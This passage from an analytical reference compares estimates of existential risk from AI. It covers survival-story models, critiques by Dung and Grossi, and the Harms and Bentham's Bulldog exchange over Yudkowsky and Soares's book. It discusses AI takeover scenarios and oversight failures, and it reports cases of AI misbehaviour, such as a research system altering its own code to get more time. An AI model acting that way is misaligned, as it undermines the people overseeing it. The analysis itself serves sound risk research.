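Two of the paper's other figures are wrong. It puts the risk between about 24% and 81% for someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, but the lower figure should be 32%. It also reports that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. In fact, the pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the optimist does, and the optimist's estimate of the chance of survival is about three times the pessimist's.

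Although this list is organized around survival, destruction still requires four separate failures, so the arithmetic has the same form as Carlsmith's. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is the 1 in 2ⁿ that Soares warned about, so this isn't the kind of list Soares asked for. But people start from a different assumption. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. If that leads readers to give each way out a lower probability than they otherwise would, their risk estimates will rise, even though the number of steps still lowers them.

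Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", and that anyone who disagrees must be very confident in the survival stories. They point out that if AI has a 20% chance of becoming extremely powerful, alignment and oversight must together have at least a 75% chance of saving humanity to keep the risk at 5% or below. But they reach 75% if each has a 50% chance, given that the one before it has failed. Giving each of the four stories a 53% chance puts the risk just below 5%, and giving each a two-thirds chance puts it at 1.2%. Those are moderate opinions, so the paper's case for 5% depends on whether its challenges to the stories are strong enough to keep each one's chance near or below 50%.

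Dung, whose own premise chain the paper cites alongside Carlsmith's, identified a way of surviving that the list leaves out. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) describes a future with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. The list misses this future because AI hasn't been banned, the systems aren't all aligned and people aren't overseeing them. Since the method can miss ways of surviving, Dung says it gives an upper bound on the risk, whereas a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lower bound. He recommends using both. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one estimate must be wrong.

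The check works only if both estimates cover the same outcome and the same years. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 and an estimate for the next few thousand years could differ greatly without conflicting. An overconfident answer can also push either bound past the true figure.

Cappelen and colleagues agreed to add Dung's scenario as a fifth story and accepted that their method gives an upper bound in principle, though they doubted it overestimates the risk by much. In the moderate optimist's case, a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve the risk to 3.1%, below their own threshold of 5%.

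### Sorting people by the story they rely on

The imaginary people in the table differ both in how worried they are and in where they expect safety to come from. Suppose one person gives cultural plateau a 70% chance and the other three stories 10% each, while another gives oversight 70% and the rest 10% each. Both put the risk at 22%, but they should have different priorities.

Cappelen and colleagues show why with an imaginary case. In 2030, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nobody is hurt, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Someone who relies on oversight will want the best safety devices available. Someone who relies on a ban has to consider that preventing a limited accident may also prevent the ban. She might prefer to hold companies liable for accidents instead of requiring a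 licence before release, and prepare to push for a ban when an accident happens. Cappelen and colleagues later said they don't support causing accidents. Someone who relies on alignment might want to treat AI systems well, so that the systems have less reason to fight people for control.

The survival stories show these preferences more directly than six premise scores do. A low probability for disempowerment could mean that the person who gave it trusts governments to ban AI, engineers to shut it down or rival systems to keep it in check. The survival stories list those reasons separately. But they give less detail about how a catastrophe would unfold, and they leave out how much damage AI might do before people respond.

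### Grossi's criticism

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues' Swiss cheese model is too linear. In this common model of accident prevention, each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only if the holes line up. Grossi gives Covid-19 as a case where the safeguards are independent, since closing a border doesn't affect whether people wash their hands. But the safeguards against AI may depend on one another. For example, the best tool for overseeing a powerful AI system may be another AI system, so if nobody can align AI, people may lose their means of oversight too.

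As Grossi accepts, the formula can handle this overlap, because each probability is conditional on the earlier failures. The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues recognise some of the overlap, saying that a conflict between AI and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder.

Grossi goes further and argues that even someone with no information should put the risk above 6.25%. He divides oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats such a person as indifferent between them. If alignment fails, only the second kind can work, so oversight's chance of working falls from 50% to 25%. This raises the risk to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, based on banning the research, which brings the risk to 10.4%.

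In the first step of the argument, Grossi halves the paper's 50% for oversight to exclude methods that need aligned AI. But that figure already assumes that alignment has failed, which excludes those methods. His reasoning would work if the 50% assumed nothing about whether alignment had succeeded, and if the methods that don't need aligned AI were equally likely to work either way.

His assumptions also contradict one another. He gives alignment a 50% chance and says that if it succeeds, the oversight methods that depend on it are certain to work, so those methods must also have a 50% chance. But he also says that they make up exactly half of oversight's total chance of working, which must then be 100%, and that would make the risk zero instead of 9.4%.

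The principle of indifference is a weak basis for any of these figures, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Treating the four survival stories and destruction as five equally likely outcomes would put the risk at 20%. Dividing alignment into several kinds, such as AI systems that ignore people and AI systems that leave for space, and giving each a 50% chance would bring the risk well below 6.25%. Grossi acknowledges that the principle is controversial. His point about shared tools is stronger without the principle, as a reason to think carefully before giving oversight as much as a 50% chance in a world where alignment has failed.

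The rest of his commentary is about the difference between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. One kind of uncertainty is about which possibilities exist. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a category for other survival stories, but Grossi doubts that anyone could give it a sensible number. Giving it a 50% chance would lower the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1%. If the category turned out to contain four stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.4%.

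That second step raises the category's total chance of success from 50% to 94% by giving each of the four stories 50%. Someone who still believed the original 50% would have to give each story only about 16%. Still, the example shows how arbitrary a number for unknown stories can be. It also undermines Grossi's earlier claim that a person with no information should put the risk above 6.25%, since an allowance for unknown stories could easily bring the risk back down.

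The other uncertainty is about what an attempt to survive would lead to. Grossi imagines that an accident persuades governments to restrict AI and funding dries up, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. Safety research has fallen behind by then, so oversight is less likely to work than if nobody had attempted a ban. He suggests something similar happened with nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents may have slowed the development of safer reactors. The AI might also conclude from the attempt that people are a threat to it.

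His most useful objection is that a single probability for oversight, given that no ban is in force, mixes futures where a ban failed with futures where nobody tried for one. If the two are equally likely, and oversight has a 30% chance in the first and 60% in the second, the combined probability is 45%. The formula gives the right total but doesn't show that trying for a ban could do harm, so two people could agree on 45% and still disagree about whether to try.

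### The reviewers in the new scheme

Each reviewer's six answers also show how that person expected survival to happen. For each person, the table divides 100% between catastrophe and survival, with survival split by which premise fails first. As before, Wallace's blank counts as 100%, and Soares's column uses his quick answers. The calculations are this reference's own, and some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

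| First premise to fail | Carlsmith | Soares | Aschenbrenner | Wallace | Anonymous 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 35% | 15% | 75% | 90% | 10% |
| Incentives | 13% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 45% |
| Alignment difficulty | 31% | 9% | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| High-impact failures | 7% | 4% | 3% | under 1% | 32% |
| Disempowerment | 8% | 4% | 4% | 1% | under 1% |
| Catastrophe | under 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
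| None (catastrophe happens) | 5% | 69% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Nearly all of Wallace's confidence comes from the 90% chance he gives that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070. That is a delay, so his timelines don't match a technical plateau, which would be a permanent barrier. He expected people to understand AI goals quite well by the time they could build such systems, so over thousands of years he would be relying mostly on alignment.

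Aschenbrenner's place also changes when the question is split by ways of surviving. He relied on competing powers to check a rogue system, which is close to Dung's fifth story, although he had in mind countries and their weapons as well as rival AI systems. Some of the takeovers he imagined were by AI with only slightly wrong goals, and Cappelen and colleagues could count those as survival through alignment.

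Anonymous 1's answers are harder to classify. In 45% of the futures they describe, people could build APS systems but have no strong incentive to. No scientific barrier or ban prevents it, so neither plateau quite fits. If collections of narrower tools are used instead, as Carlsmith thought possible, those tools might be extremely powerful without goals of their own. In another 32%, warning shots and ordinary feedback prevent a major disaster. This counts as oversight if engineers correct the systems and as a cultural plateau if governments ban them, but the score alone doesn't show which.

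Soares wrote that most of his hope for survival came from having more time than he expected, and he too seems to value that time mainly as a chance to solve alignment. But most of his hope for a good outcome rested on some surprise he hadn't thought of. Such a surprise belongs in the survival-story scheme's category for unknown stories, whose probability Grossi thinks nobody can estimate.

Disagreements about what AI systems will want mostly still fall on the alignment step when the question is split by ways of surviving. Garfinkel and Thorstad doubted that such systems would seek power, which lowered their estimates for alignment difficulty and would raise their estimates for the alignment story. Svarc raises a similar objection to Cappelen and colleagues.

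Disagreements about institutions are the ones that move most between premises when the question is split by ways of surviving. Soares and Carlsmith argued about warning shots while discussing premises 4 and 5, and a similar disagreement about human competence affected premise 3. In the new scheme, much of that argument belongs under cultural plateau. The two could then focus on how large an accident would have to be before governments banned the research, and how likely it is that anyone would survive an accident of that size to impose the ban.

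## A premise-by-premise exchange over a 2025 book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at almost every mental task. In their view, such a system would acquire goals that nobody chose, because engineers train these systems instead of designing them line by line. They also expect that a superintelligence would have little use for people and would easily defeat them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics had lacked a standard argument to answer, and that this book came closest to one.

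Bentham's Bulldog, a blogger who often writes about philosophy, responded to the book in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He split the risk into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, went through the stages one by one in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. The two also corresponded, so Harms could ask what an estimate meant before criticizing it, which someone reading a table of scores cannot do. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that Harms had paraphrased his stages accurately.

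### Five chances to escape

Each stage is a way to avoid catastrophe, like the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, and each probability assumes that the earlier stages have failed to prevent it. The last two columns are this reference's own calculations.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Share of all futures saved at this stage | Total risk if it never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 10.0% | 2.9% |
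| 2. Ordinary training aligns them by default | 70% | 63.0% | 8.6% |
| 3. Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 18.9% | 8.6% |
| 4. People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| 5. AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| None (catastrophe) | | 2.6% | |

The two alignment stages save 82% of the futures. If neither ever worked, the total would be 29%.

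Harms doesn't give his own set of numbers, and he detests the habit of reducing people's views to a single probability of doom, so there is no way to calculate log shares for this pair. The closest he comes to an overall estimate is saying that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone builds a superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Bentham's Bulldog's figure on the same condition is 2.9%. Lowering either of his 70% answers to 48% would raise that figure to 5%, but Harms calls himself very pessimistic and presumably thinks the risk is far higher than 5%.

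### Whether a ban counts as an escape

Bentham's Bulldog thinks somebody will probably build superintelligent agents because progress has been fast and companies are spending trillions. His 10% doubt includes the possibility that artificial agents never work well and the possibility that governments ban them. When Harms asked what period he had in mind, he answered "at any point till the very distant future". Harms thought it a wild idea that people might go centuries without building such a machine, but he didn't press the point, partly because the 10% included a ban. Because the 10% has no deadline, it isn't comparable to Carlsmith's 35% chance that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070.

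The ban caused a more important misunderstanding. The book's claim is about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, and MIRI's *The Problem* likewise calls extinction the default outcome if governments don't intervene. Harms says a global ban is MIRI's greatest hope. He argues that much of his opponent's optimism comes from futures in which people stop before building a superintelligence, and that this part should count as agreement with the book.

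The estimates don't support his claim. If somebody builds a superintelligence and nobody ever shuts it down, stages one and four drop out, and Bentham's Bulldog's other three answers imply a 7.2% chance of catastrophe. That is nearly three times his published total but far below the book's claim. *The title is reasonable* argues that many of the book's critics don't particularly disagree with its core thesis once they pay attention to the wording. That may be true of others, but Bentham's Bulldog would still disagree with most of the thesis.

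### Friendly models or weak ones

The second stage lowers the total the most. Bentham's Bulldog uses alignment "by default" to mean that a superintelligence built with roughly today's methods wouldn't kill or disempower everyone. His main evidence is that current chatbots are friendly. He also finds the reasoning they write out before answering harmless, and he argues that if training led to dangerous goals by default, some model would already have seriously considered taking over.

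Harms doesn't accept that the models are friendly, and points to Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot, to a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and to xAI's Grok. He thinks no existing model is aligned, and that most look friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. When he raised this privately, Bentham's Bulldog replied, "It's not really that they were nice so much as that they weren't agentic." This reply concedes a lot, because a system that rarely acts on its own provides little evidence about how a capable agent would behave, but the review still gives 70%.

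They also disagree about what a warning sign would look like. Harms doesn't expect models to have thought about world domination yet, because training doesn't reward such thoughts and the models aren't strategic enough to come up with the idea themselves. He expects smaller signs first and thinks they have already appeared, such as an automated research system altering its own code to get more time. He also predicts that a model's first real thoughts of takeover will sound kind, perhaps a plan to reach more people so that it can help them all. If he is right, the clean record that reassures Bentham's Bulldog would be much the same whether or not the models were safe.

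The underlying disagreement is about how far training carries over to new situations. The book compares AI training to evolution, which favored people who had many children but produced people who use birth control. Bentham's Bulldog answers that evolution had no engineer, whereas developers can decide what they want and test a model in many environments. Harms agrees that this difference is important but doubts that developers will foresee technologies nobody has invented. He points to condoms, which nothing in our ancestors' lives prepared them for. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more cautiously optimistic, calling it "at least plausible" that obedience learned in training would survive when a system gains the power to do whatever it wants.

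One of Harms's objections may have rested on a misreading. The review repeatedly refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Harms replied that developers might not make meaningful use of RLHF to build a superintelligence, and gave less than a 70% chance that they would. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader called 1a3orn pointed out that the review defines its term as "roughly the methods we're currently using" and was probably using RLHF as shorthand for all of them. Harms admitted that he should have checked, and added a note saying that much of his section might fail. Another reader thought he had conceded too much, because the review doesn't use the term that way consistently.

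The objection that RLHF may become obsolete doesn't apply to the broader reading, but the argument about weak models still does. Harms added that anyone who trusts current methods in general has to explain why several companies' models have behaved badly.

People in the exchange also meant different things by "aligned." 1a3orn argued that an AI doing a person's job needs only to be more ethical than the person it replaces, while Harms seemed to want one that had solved moral philosophy. Harms said he would accept the human standard if he were confident that the AI would never hold a great deal of power. A commenter on the original review thought ordinary training might make AI systems kind enough to spare humanity but not kind enough to give it much say over the future. By that standard, alignment by default could prevent extinction and still end in permanent disempowerment, which the 2.6%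 figure is supposed to include.

### One question about alignment or two

In the third stage, researchers have another 70% chance of success if ordinary training fails. Harms asked why this was a separate stage. The two chances together leave a 9% chance of failure (0.3 × 0.3), so someone answering a single question about alignment would have to say 91% to give the same total.

Nobody seems to have asked Bentham's Bulldog that single question. An answer of 80% would have made his total 5.8%, and 70% would have made it 8.6%. In the experiments on car faults, people gave a cause more weight when the researchers split it into two. Here the split gives extra weight to success, so there is some reason to expect a lower answer to the single question.

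Harms's stronger complaint is double counting. As reasons for optimism at stage three, Bentham's Bulldog lists steering an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments, but stage three applies only if this kind of training wasn't enough. He also lists ways to catch a scheming AI, such as lie detectors and staged opportunities to misbehave. Harms replies that catching an AI doesn't fix it, and that if the discovery frightens people into stopping, that effect should be counted under stage one or stage four.

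An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 75% chance that alignment is easy. Ordinary training and later research each have a 90% chance of working if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each approach on its own then has a 70% chance of working (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). But if ordinary training fails, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 25% to 75%, and later research has only a 30% chance. Someone who gave 70% both times would have forgotten to condition the second estimate on the failure of ordinary training. With 30% at stage three, Bentham's Bulldog's total would be 6.0%.

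His second 70% could still be right if he started from a higher figure. He expects AI systems that are clever enough to be useful but not yet dangerous to help with later research, and he thinks people could check their work. Harms answers that checking most of it isn't enough, just as someone who understands 90% of a proof can't assume that it's valid. Harms also points out that the methods must arrive in time and that every developer who matters must use them. They disagree about research and competition, and rewording the stages wouldn't resolve that.

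### Near misses and the power to win

Bentham's Bulldog expects that before a misaligned AI is strong enough to take over, it will do something alarming, such as killing many people or making a failed takeover attempt. He puts the chance that people would then shut it down at 60%, though later in the review he calls this "around coinflip odds". He cites Chernobyl as a precedent, because countries closed nuclear plants afterward despite what he considers very low risks. Harms replies sarcastically that plenty of plants kept running and that countries are still building more.

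Harms and Bentham's Bulldog both expect a period when AI is frightening but not yet able to take over, and they disagree mainly about how governments will respond. Harms doubts that the fear will be strong enough to stop development in time. Asked for the smallest event that would stop it, Bentham's Bulldog suggested the first murder by an AI, or a long-running criminal enterprise. Harms thinks some AI systems are already knowingly committing crimes. After a warning shot such as a biological weapon made by AI, he thinks governments are more likely to close civilian projects and spend heavily on state-controlled ones, racing against other countries. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to tell whether such events will come, but that humanity isn't prepared to make full use of them.

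Harms argues that 60% is far too high because five things have to happen: the AI must be scary, and people must notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, he says, the chance of all five is about one in three. He objects to this kind of reasoning elsewhere. The five steps are closely related, since people who had banded together and won would probably find it easier to agree on a ban. If each step had a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the result would be 59%, almost exactly his opponent's 60%. Accepting one in three would raise the total only to 4.4%.

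Part of the dispute is about where stage four belongs. Harms says he would prefer to merge it with stage one, even if the probability stayed fairly high. The near misses that Bentham's Bulldog describes involve systems that aren't yet at full strength, so a resulting ban might well come before anyone had built a superintelligence. Catastrophe would then be avoided at stage one, although Bentham's Bulldog counts this at stage four.

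At the last stage, he gives a 20% chance that a superintelligence couldn't kill or disempower everyone. It might need experiments that it couldn't hide, or there might be no cheap technology that kills everybody. Harms objects that by this stage nobody has stopped the AI, so it may not need to hide, and it could have money, laboratories and human helpers. He adds that it could win by outcompeting people economically or persuading them to hand over control. The reasons for the 20% are mostly about killing, while Harms's examples are mostly about disempowerment, so some of the difference arises because the stage counts either outcome.

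Bentham's Bulldog also made the one marked correction to a probability at this stage. He had given a 30% chance that AI would be unable to win, partly because he thought advanced models could run only in data centres. He lowered the figure to 20% in January 2026 after learning that a personal computer could probably run one, which raised his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

### Whether he really conditioned

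Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage objection but denied that it applied to him. "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages," he wrote, adding that people also make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes right, but replied that telling yourself you are conditioning doesn't mean you have done it. The reinforcement-learning example at stage three is good evidence for Harms's point.

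He also criticized a remark in the review about taking "the outside view on each step", meaning relying on general considerations such as the spread of expert opinion. Someone could use the same method to ask whether humanity will survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. If a 99% chance of survival felt reasonable for each year, the risk over the century would be 63%. That total would mostly reflect the number of steps, the same complaint Soares had made about Carlsmith's chain.

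In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog imagines a person who finds the questions too hard and answers 50% to all five, which gives a risk of 3.1%. He presents this as support for a low estimate, but it also means that someone with no opinion on any stage would end up within a percentage point of his carefully argued 2.6%. Harms would replace the five stages with two, whether people build a superintelligence and whether it goes badly if they do. The same undecided person would then put the risk at 25%.

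Relying on experts for each step also gives a different answer from relying on them for the total. The review mentions thoughtful people with much higher estimates, including Lifland at about a third. If Bentham's Bulldog gave Lifland's total a 10% chance of being right and otherwise kept his own, his average would be 5.7%. He answers that uncertainty about many separate steps still leaves the risk low. That works if the pessimists might be wrong about one step and right about another, but less well if they would be right about most of the steps together. A commenter similarly said that errors in the steps were probably correlated.

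The list may also leave out other routes to disaster. Harms mentions a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and a slow loss of human influence without any takeover. The rogue system fits badly with stage two, because the paraphrase both men accepted requires only that "the large majority" of powerful AI systems be aligned. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates about an 8% chance of catastrophe from other uses of AI, so his 2.6% was not meant to cover everything. He considered lowering his total by adding a term for ways of avoiding disaster he hadn't thought of, but decided against it.

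### What the questions could settle

Harms cleared up some of these misunderstandings with short questions, which brought out the deadline at stage one, the size of a sufficient warning shot and the private remark about agents. A commenter who had debated Bentham's Bulldog for the series Doom Debates wrote under Harms's essay that he had warned Bentham's Bulldog about the multiple-stage objection but hadn't managed to pin down the problem with his stages. Going through the stages in writing pinned it down better than the live debate had.

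But this is a single exchange between two people who wanted to understand each other, and one of them works for the institute whose views he was defending. It shows that a difference in scores may reflect a difference in definitions, but not how often that happens. It also doesn't identify a crux. Alignment is the best candidate because changing the two answers about it would move Bentham's Bulldog's total the most, but Harms never said what his own total would be if he came to trust current methods.

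Harms and Bentham's Bulldog didn't agree on what "overconfident" means. Harms called Bentham's Bulldog very confident because an estimate of 2.6% implies a 97.4% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Readers objected that confidence can also mean how settled an estimate is, or how far it departs from what most people would expect beforehand. Harms said he would ask which meaning Bentham's Bulldog had intended.

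### Other ways to divide the same book

Other reviewers split the book's case differently. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. It adds two implicit premises that it says the book barely argues for. None of the explicit premises is about whether anyone will build a superintelligence, so a reader can score them without first deciding whether a ban counts against the book.

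Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. He gives reasons on each question but no probabilities. His first question combines the two alignment stages, so it avoids the problem of the 91%. Under the second, he includes the possibility that billions of other capable AI agents might stop any one system from taking over, a defence missing from Bentham's Bulldog's list of stages. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the agents could instead work together against people.

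The third question is broader than warning shots. Kraus thinks the book sometimes assumes that society will reach superintelligence without noticing the danger, when job losses, scams and attacks could alarm the public and lead to regulation long before then. Kraus adds that developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on AI too weak to kill everyone may reveal little about AI strong enough to do so. Kraus replies that they don't explain why they expect such a sharp difference between the two.

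That expectation affects at least three of the five stages, though it isn't a stage itself. If abilities jump suddenly, friendly behavior in weak models is poor evidence about strong ones, researchers have less time to improve their methods, and a near miss is less likely to come before a catastrophe. Harms thinks the behavior of weak models is a poor guide to strong ones even though he accepts there will be a frightening period in between. He and Bentham's Bulldog could therefore agree that progress will be gradual and still disagree about alignment.
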